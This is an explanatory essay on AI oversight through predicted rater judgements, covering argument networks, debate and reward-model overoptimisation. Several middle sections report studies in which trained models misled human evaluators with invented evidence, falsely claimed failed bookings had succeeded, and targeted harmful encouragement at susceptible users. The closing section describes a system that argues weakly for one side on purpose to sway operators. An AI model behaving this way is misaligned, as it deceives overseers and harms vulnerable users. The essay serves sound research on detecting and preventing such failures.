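Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that each of five raters would approve each of two outputs. The estimates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on output A, and 0.55 for all five raters on output B.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.55 | A |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.55 | A |
| Raters who favour this output over the other | 3 | 2 | A |
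| Chance that at least three approve | 78% | 59% | A |
| Chance that at least four approve | 14% | 26% | B |
| Raters more likely than not to approve | 3 | 5 | B |
| Product | 0.007 | 0.050 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.55 | B |

The chances that three or four raters approve assume that the raters' answers are independent. Every number in the table comes from the same ten predictions, so even perfect predictions would not settle which output should win. Some rules also discard information. Counting the raters who are more likely than not to approve gives B five out of five, though on average fewer than three would approve it.

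Bakker and colleagues used a formula from welfare economics that covers several of these rules. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted levels of agreement, the score is

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the score favours the least satisfied people. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 1 the score approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outputs in the same order as the product, and as α grows without limit the score approaches the minimum. In the example, B overtakes A once α passes about 0.17, so favouring the two unhappy raters even slightly changes the winner.

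Bakker and colleagues compared different values of α with real participants and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the lowest agreement within a group. This may be because a model trained to write consensus statements rarely produces anything as divisive as A. A policy trained to get a high score might produce such outputs often if the rule rewarded them.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze method because a bare majority can override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues had found that minorities influenced the wording, since minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements, equal to the minority's average size, and 36% in the revised ones. But these are averages, and Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group. They propose the proportional veto core, an idea from 1981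 that gives each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of the voters all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to statement *c*, then *c* cannot win.

The guarantee depends on which statements count as possible. If A and B are equally common, the three raters who prefer A can veto B. They are 60% of the voters, so they need to prefer more than 40% of the possible statements to B, and A makes up 50%. If the drafting model instead writes nine statements like B for every one like A, the two raters who dislike A can veto it. They are 40% of the voters, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the statements to A, and they prefer 90%. A's supporters can no longer veto B. Chooi and colleagues accept that someone must choose the source of statements carefully. In oversight, the policy might be the source, and it could then influence the vetoes by producing many variants of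 one answer.

In simulations that used preferences generated by ChatGPT rather than votes from real people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that failed this test badly. An algorithm designed around vetoes did much better. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly also did well, but not when their instructions were poorly matched to the population.

A scoring function could also learn its rule from data. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model judges score answers on separate criteria, such as truthfulness and clarity. A small network trained to combine the ten scores explained 58% of the variation in overall ratings, compared with 50% for their mean and 35% for the best single judge. The network was also more robust when the team distorted the judges' scales. However,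 the "human" ratings came from another language model playing 14 characters, from a child to a chief executive. Harmlessness was among the criteria least useful for predicting these ratings, so a rule learned from preferences could give almost no weight to something the overseers care about. Learning a rule for proof steps would require steps whose correctness someone had independently established.

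*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) recommends that benchmarks with several objectives report each one separately and combine them only by an explicit formula, so that other people can propose different trade-offs. The same practice would suit a scoring function, because a log of only the means, 0.58 and 0.55, would not show that two raters would probably reject A.

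### Dividing an argument into nodes

A panel can judge a paragraph as a whole, but not a proof that takes years to read. Barstad therefore divides an argument into a network of nodes. Some nodes state an assumption, which a rater can accept or reject. Others contain a step, which consists of assumptions, a conclusion, and a short argument that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A rater judging a step needs to decide only whether the conclusion follows, so they might accept the step even if they think the conclusion is false. One node's conclusion can be another's assumption, and the network records these links so that a program can trace them. Each node must also explain unclear terms and avoid ambiguous grammar.

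The scoring function can require every step to fit one of a few templates, each with fixed wording and some blanks. For divisibility, a template might read:

*n* is divisible by [a]. *n* is divisible by [b]. No whole number greater than 1 divides both [a] and [b]. Therefore *n* is divisible by [a × b].

The false step about 24 fits this template only if it includes the claim that no whole number greater than 1 divides both 4 and 6. Many raters who would accept the original step would notice that 2 divides both. The template helps by forcing the policy to state a claim it could otherwise leave out. A badly written template that omitted the third sentence would allow the same mistake for every pair of numbers. Barstad would use few templates, make each as restrictive as possible, and prefer ones that apply to many subjects.

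In a network, raters could also approve a general rule of inference, which a program would then apply. Raters would judge the rule once instead of every step that uses it. This would require far fewer predictions, but it suits mathematics and code better than subjects where a term's meaning shifts from case to case.

### Questions about steps and questions about questions

The scoring function has to check more than whether raters agree with a step, because a policy could write a sound step but link it to the wrong node or use an assumption it had not listed. Barstad would therefore predict raters' answers to questions about the argument's structure, such as whether the text really has the given statement as its conclusion, whether the list of assumptions is complete, and whether the step follows the template. Some checks, such as counting words or finding sentences with too many nested clauses,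 do not need a predicted rater.

An AI system that chose the questions could rig the score, for instance by asking whether a step meets an odd standard that only the arguments for one conclusion would fail. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad suggests predicting how raters would judge the questions too. Raters might say which of two questions is vaguer, or whether a question looks designed to count against one conclusion instead of testing arguments in general. People could write acceptable sample questions, and the scoring function would accept a new question only if raters were predicted to rank it high enough against those samples.

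Each extra layer depends on more predictions. If the predictor is wrong about how raters would judge a step, it may also be wrong about how they would judge a question about that step. The last layer therefore needs to be something that people have written and checked themselves, such as the samples or a fixed list of questions.

Barstad would also give extra weight to raters who are hard to convince of contradictory claims. Eight of the ten raters accept the false step. If each of them has a weight of 1 and each of the two objectors has a weight of *w*, weighted approval is 8 / (8 + 2*w*), which falls from 80% when *w* is 1 to 50% when *w* is 4. But the same weights would let two reliable raters block a sound step if they shared a misunderstanding.

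A subtler method is to look for unusual patterns of disagreement. Barstad imagines a suspicious step that 1% of the most reliable raters reject, when most steps are rejected by fewer than 0.1%. With 99% approval, the step would pass almost any threshold, but the tenfold rise in objections might mean that something is wrong. To detect that rise, predicted probabilities would have to be accurate to well under one percentage point. Existing predictors would probably miss it, since the lowest calibration error that Jung and colleagues' Simulated Annotators method achieved was 3.9 points. Checking the pattern with real people would also take hundreds of reliable raters, because a group of 50 would usually include no one who objects.

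### How errors compound

A chain of steps is sound only if every step holds. If each of *n* steps independently holds with probability *p*, the whole chain holds with probability *p*ⁿ. A chain of 100 steps therefore holds with a probability of about 37% if each step has a 99% chance of holding, and about 90% if each has a 99.9% chance.

This makes some simple scores misleading. If 99 steps have a predicted approval of 99% and one has 1%, the mean is 98%, even though the argument depends on a step that raters would almost certainly reject. The minimum reflects the bad step but ignores length, so a single step with 99% predicted approval scores the same as a chain of a hundred such steps. A threshold on each step also ignores length. If every step of a forty-step proof just reaches the required 90%, and the predictions are independent, the chance that rater 17 would accept them all is only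 1.5%.

This problem can also affect sound proofs. If rater 17 slips on 10% of answers, their chance of accepting every step of a perfect forty-step proof is also 1.5%. Predicting settled answers would avoid those slips. Using several raters could also help. If three raters are each right about 99% of steps and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99.97%, and the chance that all 100 majority verdicts are right is 97%. However, careful people often make mistakes on the same steps, so the real gain would be smaller.

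A network can also support its conclusion by more than one route. If each route independently holds with probability *r*, at least one of two routes holds with probability

1 − (1 − r)²

Two independent routes that each have a 37% chance of holding give about a 60% chance that at least one holds. If the routes always fail together, the chance is still 37%.

| Support for the conclusion | Chance that it holds |
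|---|---|
| One route of 100 independent steps at 99% | 37% |
| One route of 100 independent steps at 99.9% | 90% |
| Two separate routes of 100 steps at 99% | 60% |
| Two such routes that share half their steps | 51% |
| Two such routes whose errors always coincide | 37% |
| 100 uses of one general rule that is 99% likely to be sound | 99% |

Shared errors make a second route less valuable, because two routes that look different may rely on the same hidden mistake. But they make a single long chain safer. If a chain uses the same rule one hundred times, those uses are either all correct or all wrong, so together they carry no more risk than a single use. Someone estimating the strength of a network therefore needs to know which errors occur together as well as how common they are.

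Barstad suggests estimating the result by simulation. The scoring function gives each node a chance of being correct and estimates which nodes are likely to fail together. In each round, it randomly marks each node as correct or incorrect, then checks whether the correct nodes are enough to get from the assumptions to the conclusion. If they are enough in 6,000 of 10,000 rounds, the conclusion gets a score of 60%. Simulation can handle networks in which routes branch and rejoin, where a simple formula would be hard to write.

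The simulation needs the chance that each node is correct, but the predictor gives the chance that a rater would accept it. Barstad would use a score for each node to convert the second into the first, which requires evidence about how often nodes with a given score are correct. Without that evidence, the 60% is at best an estimate of how often predicted raters would accept enough of the argument.

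### Letting debaters choose the step

Debate avoids most of these judgements by having the two AI systems find the step that matters. Suppose one debater defends a chain of 100 steps and a second debater thinks it contains a mistake. The second debater says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After at most seven choices, one step is left for the judge. If the judge is right about 99% of steps, there is one chance for the judge to make an error instead of a hundred.

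The saving depends on the critic finding the mistake. If the critic can't, the judge may see only a sound step and approve the argument, even though a verdict on every step would have exposed the problem. This is a serious weakness because some arguments have flaws that are very hard to locate. A network doesn't need a critic to find the flaw, but it needs accurate predictions for all 100 steps. Barstad thinks debate may need less computation and may work better with systems of roughly human ability. He hopes networks would give stronger assurance against deception by far more capable systems.

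Operators of a debate might need predictors mainly for training, because a person could judge the last step of an important debate in half an hour. Judging all 100 steps of a network at the same speed would take 50 hours. A persuasive debater also has more opportunity to influence raters in a debate, who see an exchange between two sides that are each trying to win, whereas raters in a network can judge a step without knowing the wider argument.

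Later debate protocols treat human judgement as an oracle. Doubly-efficient debate, which Irving helped to design, starts with a question-answering procedure that may consult human judgement many times. One AI system states the result and what a human would say at each consultation. The other can challenge any of those answers, and the judge checks only the disputed one. If an honest system wins, its stated result is therefore what the procedure would produce with real human judgements, though that result may still be wrong if the humans are.

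When people don't always answer a question the same way, the debaters have to state probabilities, and the judge has to collect several answers to check each one. The protocol also needs a procedure in which small errors in these probabilities can't change the result much. A plain chain of 100 steps doesn't meet this requirement, because lowering each step from 100% to 99% lowers the result from 100% to 37%. Small errors are also hard to detect. Distinguishing 50% from 51% takes roughly 10,000 answers, and rater 17 can't give that many independent answers to the same question. A predictor can produce 10,000 answers in minutes, but they reflect only the predictor's estimate.

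### Whether every call reaches the same person

A scoring function may query the predictor hundreds of times about one argument and treat all the answers as one person's judgements. But the predictor is uncertain what that person, say rater 17, is like, so each answer may reflect a different guess about them.

Suppose the smallest natural number is taken to be 0 in step 8 and 1 in step 31. Mathematicians use both conventions. Rater 17 always follows one of them and would accept exactly one of the two steps, but nothing in the file shows which. The predictor correctly gives each step a 50% chance of being accepted. If the scoring function draws a random answer from each prediction separately, it gets two acceptances a quarter of the time and two rejections a quarter of the time, although rater 17 would never give either pair.

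Defining "natural number" would fix this example, but people have many other settled views that a file does not record. High probabilities do not remove the problem either. Suppose rater 17 has noticed that ten assumptions can't all be true and has decided to reject one, but the predictor can't tell which. It gives each assumption a 90% chance of acceptance, so all ten pass a 90% threshold, though there is no chance that rater 17 would accept them all. With the same ten predictions, that chance would be 35% if the answers were independent, and 90% if one unknown fact about rater 17 decided all of them together.

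Tests that compare one prediction with one answer can't detect this, because every individual probability is right. Operators would have to ask the same rater related questions and check the combinations of answers. An argument with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps to check, and the example with ten assumptions shows that a predictor could get every pair nearly right and still be wrong about the whole set.

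One remedy is to choose a version of the rater at the start of each round of the simulation and keep it throughout. The predictor draws an answer to step 8, adds that answer to the file, and uses the longer file to predict step 31:

P(both accepted) = P(step 8 accepted) × P(step 31 accepted | step 8 accepted)

In the example, the second factor is zero, so the two steps are never both accepted in the same round. To estimate such factors accurately, the predictor needs training data in which the same people answered many related questions. This method can also spread mistakes, since an unlikely answer drawn early in a round affects every later prediction in that round.

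Another option is to accept that each call simulates a slightly different version of rater 17 and treat the versions as a committee. If the file is detailed, the versions will differ little, and the committee might still judge separate steps well. Taking the majority answer over several calls would remove occasional odd answers, but it would not settle a question on which the predictor's answers split evenly.

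The committee is a poor substitute when the scoring function gives more weight to raters who are harder to convince of contradictions. The predicted rater 17 will sometimes accept in one call that 0 is the smallest natural number and in another that 1 is. The scoring function could then give rater 17 less weight because of a contradiction that the real rater 17 would never accept.

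## How training against the score exploits raters and predictors

A scoring function that works well on ordinary arguments may stop working once a policy is trained against it. Training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, whatever the reason for their high scores, so a fault that affects one output in a thousand before training can affect most outputs afterwards.

### Two routes to an undeserved score

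Suppose a policy earns reward for each proof step that rater 17 is predicted to accept. A false step can earn reward through a predictor error, such as when unfamiliar notation leads to a prediction of acceptance even though rater 17 would see the mistake at once. It can also earn reward through a rater error, such as when a plausible but faulty explanation would convince rater 17 and the prediction of acceptance is correct.

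Developers can fix the first fault by collecting fresh labels, which are the rater's real answers on outputs the policy now produces. Rater 17 rejects the step with the odd notation, the developers add that answer to the training data, and the predictor then gives similar steps a lower chance of being accepted. But rater 17 accepts the step with the faulty explanation, so adding that answer only makes the predictor more confident that the rater will accept similar steps.

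Neither route requires intent to deceive. A policy's outputs vary, some happen to contain the odd notation or the faulty explanation, and training favours them because they score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Rewarding whatever looked right to a person was enough to produce this behaviour. A capable policy might also deceive people on purpose, but preventing that would not fix either problem.

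### Choosing the highest prediction

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model produces *n* outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and rater 17 has exactly a 60% chance of approving each of them. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. They average zero and are typically about 4 points in size, so an audit of random outputs would find the predictor unbiased and fairly accurate. But the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted approval averages

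60 + 3.24 × 5 ≈ 76

The highest-scoring output still deserves only 60%, and the other 16 points of its score are error. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of outputs, and the best of a million would score about 84% on average.

Real outputs differ in quality, so choosing the highest prediction usually does some good. If the real chance of approval also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's prediction averages 83% and its real approval averages 71%. Gao and colleagues give the general formula for this case. If *V* is the variance of real approval and *E* is the variance of the errors,

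expected real approval = mean + (prediction − mean) × V / (V + E)

When *V* and *E* are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, a higher prediction always means higher real approval on average, but the real gain is smaller than the predicted one.

Real approval falls only if the errors are worse among the highest predictions. Suppose one output in a thousand contains something absent from the predictor's training data, and the predictor gives each of these outputs a 95% chance of approval when the rater would approve only 20% of them. The other outputs are as before.

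| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average prediction | Winner's average real approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 71% | 65% |
| 100 | 79% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 20% |

A modest search for high predicted scores improves the output, but a larger one finds the output that the predictor overrates most. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The predictions rise all the way down the table, so they don't reveal the mistake.

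### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters, because asking people about every output would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, as real approval does in the table.

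To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as they become more different. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score *R* followed

best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's failures pull it down. With best-of-*n*, the score peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the policy is no better than at the start. The team chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 outputs, then used it to predict results for searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy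 worked much like stopping early, and did not raise the gold score at any given distance.

Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

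The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the real quality of outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and someone has to choose a good output using *M* pairwise comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*. The average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

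σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where *p* is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given request. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs uses a divergence of about 5.9, which allows a gain of at most 3.44σ. A judge who made no mistakes would get 3.24σ, so the limit is quite tight.

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. If *K* is small, the policy doesn't make full use of the data, and if *K* is much larger than the data supports, the policy risks overoptimisation. The data term grows very slowly, so when it is the smaller one, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

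Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, log *M* explained 99.0%, and *M* explained 57.1%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that the best gain grows slowly with *M*. The labels came from a model, and the team has not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

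If rater 17 takes half an hour per answer, *M* will be small, and under this rule developers can safely apply only a little optimisation against a predictor of that one person. Answers from other raters help with whatever those raters have in common with rater 17, but they help least with the judgements particular to rater 17, which were the reason for predicting that rater.

### Refreshing the predictor during training

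Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split the same total distance into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β d log k

Ten rounds would add 2.3βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. With α unchanged, refreshing would not recover what the policy loses to ordinary random error, as in the example with 1,000 equally good outputs.

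Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried refreshing. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI alignment experiments. A copy of each model served as its grader, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the expert whose judgement the grader had to predict. The expert gave a score and written comments. The researchers periodically collected the expert's feedback on the policy's latest outputs and updated the grader.

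In the table, 0% is the policy's performance before training and 100% is what it reached when it trained directly on the expert's scores. The expert made all the measurements.

| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its instructions | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on fewer expert judgements | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on more expert judgements | 100% | 100% |

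Fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with a third as many expert judgements as direct training for the stories, and a tenth as many for the plans. Rewriting the grader's instructions took fewer resources but helped little after the first update. When the grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores on the stories, overoptimisation returned within 200 training steps of every update, but the grader resisted it much better when it also learned from the expert's written reasoning. He and colleagues had found that reasons help to predict annotators' choices, and here the reasons also made the predictor harder to exploit.

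The timing of checks matters because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse. In the experiments that changed the grader's instructions, they checked for it every 50 steps, using about 100 expert judgements each time. If a human expert needed half an hour per judgement, each check would take about 50 hours. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which may be easier to imitate than a person.

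These results concern only the first route. The expert's score shows when to stop training because it falls once the policy starts exploiting the grader. If the policy found a way to fool the expert, the expert's score would keep rising, so a policy that reached 100% might have done so partly in this way.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Studying the second route requires tasks with known answers and real people to judge the outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time calls it correct, and the training reward that imitates the person's judgement. A policy can exploit predictor error, where the reward differs from the person's judgement, or rater error,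 where the person's judgement differs from the truth.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct decisions.

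The team trained the question-answering model once against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and once against one fitted to general chatbot preferences. Training raised approval in all three cases but barely improved correctness in any.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
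| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read.

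The programming result is especially relevant to rater predictors because the policy was trained against a crude imitation of the evaluators, and what it learned also worked on the real ones. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the training reward accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote for themselves, which had not been used in training.

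Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this shows about ordinary training. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But when they examined the code for the question-answering task, they found that the reward models were never given the text that the questions were about, so they could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The policy was given only the beginning of the text. They estimate that 86–88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly.

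They reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the whole text, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that the policy received incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems, but were less sure how much this mattered.

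Wen's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model had no access to the text because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, including a tool for checking quotations. Despite this dispute, the human measurements still describe these particular models, but the models are poor evidence of what happens when the reward can detect a correct answer.

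A rater predictor could easily have the same defect. In Barstad's design, raters judge a step without seeing the wider argument. The score can reflect whether the step is correct if the step contains everything raters need to judge it. But when a step depends on a fact that neither the rater nor the predictor can check, the score can reflect only how plausible the step sounds. Such facts may be common when AI systems know far more than their raters, so the flaw in the experiment could be normal when people oversee such systems.

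Future systems may also be much better at persuasion than the small models in these experiments. If a more capable system could persuade most raters of false claims, an accurate predictor of those raters would reward it for doing so.

### Singling out susceptible people

A policy that misleads only a few people may be harder to catch than one that misleads everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether training would produce such a policy in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users talked about personal problems, booked travel, asked for advice about risky choices or discussed politics.

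When every simulated user could be won over by harmful answers, the policy learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training. The team then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Each user had a short background description, which implied that they were either independent or else gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot. Only the second group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group was 2% of the population, the policy learned to recognise its members and give them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the background text did not describe these users as gullible, so the policy could use other differences to tell the groups apart.

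Targeting on this scale is hard to detect. If 2% of conversations contain the bad behaviour, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on published tests for flattery and toxic language than before training.

The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. A scoring function with extra checks could fail in the same way, because the policy trains against those checks too.

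The policy's written reasoning gives some further evidence that a policy can cause harm without aiming to. The reasoning nearly always justified the bad advice as good for the user, although it often included a willingness to manipulate users for the users' own benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. A larger limitation is that all the users were simulated. The study shows that training can find and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how common such people are or how well the same methods would work on them.

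### What the rater's file reveals

Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are safer than users in one important respect. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training rewards only tricks that work on annotators in general. A rater predictor could remove this protection, because the policy could use the same information that makes the predictor more accurate to learn which raters to fool and how.

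Suppose each of ten raters has a different blind spot. A certain false step normally has a 20% chance of getting past any of them, but wording that fits a rater's blind spot raises that rater's chance of accepting it to 80%. There is room for only one wording. If the policy does not know who will judge the step, the best it can do is guess, which gives an average acceptance rate of

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

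If it knows, it can choose the right wording every time and get 80%.

These are the raters' real answers. The policy trains on predicted answers, so it learns to exploit a rater's blind spot only if the predictions reflect it. A predictor given only the raters' ages and education might return 20% for every wording, in which case training would not favor any of them. Given interviews and past ratings as well, it might correctly predict which wording would fool rater 3 and which would fool rater 17. The predictor would then be more accurate, but the score would reward deceiving each rater in a different way. Better information about raters can therefore open the second route while closing the first.

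A predictor also makes it faster to search for a wording that would get the false step past rater 17. Trying 10,000 wordings on the real rater would take 5,000 hours at half an hour each, and rater 17 would probably become suspicious long before the end. A predictor could evaluate them all in minutes, and the earlier attempts wouldn't affect its later predictions. If one wording in 10,000 would work, the search would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

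The policy can benefit from the file without reading it. If rater 17 judges everything, the policy gradually learns from the rewards alone what rater 17 accepts. *TIGER* trained a separate policy on each researcher's reward model, so the same model always scored a given policy. For much the same reason, Williams and colleagues expect targeting to get worse when developers train separate model components for individual users.

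Designers can restore some of the protection by hiding the raters' files and identities from the policy and drawing the rater at random after the output is final. In the example, this brings the acceptance rate back to 26%. The policy can still exploit any blind spot that most raters share. The protection is also weaker when the panel is small or a few people have most of the weight, since their blind spots are then worth learning. Barstad's plan to give more weight to raters who are hard to convince of contradictory claims has this drawback. Those raters may have fewer blind spots, but each blind spot would affect the score more.

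There is still only indirect evidence that a policy will use information about raters to target them. Williams and colleagues showed that a policy uses personal details when those details predict its reward. They did not measure whether tailored arguments persuade real people better than generic ones. If the difference is small, hiding the files would do little to protect raters, because a good generic argument would fool them anyway. A direct test would be to train the same policy once against a predictor with brief files and once against a predictor with detailed files, then show real raters the false steps that scored highest.

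### Regular errors and regular successes

Yudkowsky has argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". These errors are dangerous because they are regular. If rater 17 always accepts a certain kind of false step, the policy can exploit that error repeatedly. When the rater accepts a false step because of a random slip, the policy gains nothing by repeating it, and asking the rater again will usually correct the mistake. A good rater predictor would contain a description of these regular errors in a form that a program can query.

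Barstad agrees with Yudkowsky about the errors but replies that people's successes are just as regular. People reliably get some kinds of questions right, and a scoring function could restrict arguments to those. It could identify them from features of each step of an argument, information about the rater and how confident the rater would probably be. Barstad doesn't expect people to know when their own judgement is reliable, but he thinks a system that studies many judgements could find out. A superhuman AI system could also search a huge number of demonstrations of a claim for one in which a capable person could judge every piece in a single sitting. He grants that such a demonstration may not always exist.

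Both of them could be right about people, since the same person can be reliable about arithmetic and easily misled about statistics. They disagree about whether a rule for picking out reliable judgements would still work once a policy is trained against it. Suppose a rule accepts 90% of sound steps and 1% of the false steps that would fool a rater. If one step in a hundred is false in this way and the rest are sound, only about one accepted step in 9,000 will be false. But if a policy produces 500 different false steps of this kind, there is a 99% chance that the rule will accept at least one, assuming its failures are independent. The designers choose the rule before training, and the policy can then make as many attempts as its training allows.

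Barstad's reply is strongest where a rule can exclude a whole class of errors, as the divisibility template does for mistakes like the false step about 24. Many subjects have no such template, and a rule learned from past mistakes may not cover the ones a new policy finds. Barstad doesn't require the rule to be perfect, but he would have AI systems test it by searching for high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions, to expose its failures before anyone relies on the score.

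## Testing whether contradictory conclusions can both score highly

Suppose raters approve the rule that any number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. A program that applies the rule to 12 produces a high-scoring argument that 12 is divisible by 24. There is an equally high-scoring argument that 12 is not divisible by 24, because it lies between two neighbouring multiples of 24. Even an operator who knew no arithmetic could tell that something was wrong, because the two conclusions can't both be true.

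Barstad's main safeguard is for operators to ask an AI system for the highest-scoring argument it can build for a claim and, in a separate request, for the highest-scoring argument for the claim's negation. Wiggle-room is the extent to which both can score highly. Because training rewards the system for high scores rather than for truth, it has as much reason to argue well for one side as for the other. If it could make any conclusion score highly, it would therefore reveal this whenever operators asked for both sides, which Barstad calls failing visibly.

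| Best argument for the claim | Best argument against it | What operators learn |
|---|---|---|
| High score | High score | The scoring function is unreliable here |
| High score | Low score | It favours the claim, rightly or wrongly |
| Low score | High score | It favours the negation, rightly or wrongly |
| Low score | Low score | It can't settle the question |

A function that gave every argument a score of zero would have no wiggle-room, so Barstad also measures reach, the range of questions on which at least one side can score highly. Improving one of these measures can worsen the other. For example, allowing arguments to use only precisely defined terms makes it harder to construct contradictions, but also harder to argue about anything that people can't define precisely. Barstad thinks low wiggle-room might be achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere.

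Testing a claim against its negation can miss a bad step. For example, an argument might apply the false rule only to 120, which is divisible by 24. Nobody could build a good argument for the negation, so the claim would pass. Barstad therefore proposes a second game, in which a rival AI system adds nodes to the finished network. The rival wins if the combined network contains high-scoring nodes with contradictory conclusions, at least one of them from the original. In this example, the rival could apply the same rule to 12 and win easily.

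Building the best possible argument for both sides of every question would take a lot of computation. To reduce this, AI systems could bet on how high a score they could reach, much as they bet on raters' answers in Bayes-games. Operators would then need to run the full search only some of the time.

### Trying equally hard on both sides

The test works only if the AI system makes its best effort on both requests. Suppose a system could write a high-scoring argument for either side, but its training has given it a reason to make operators believe the claim. It writes a strong argument for the claim and a weak one against it, which score 95% and 30%. A trustworthy scoring function could produce the same two scores for a true claim, so operators could not use the scores to distinguish the two cases.

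Effort could also be uneven without any such motive. The system may have learned from many more good arguments on one side, or, as Barstad acknowledges, the search for high-scoring systems may get stuck before it finds one that tries hard on every request. When an imaginary friend in his post asks how he would ensure equal effort, he leaves this "as an exercise to the reader".

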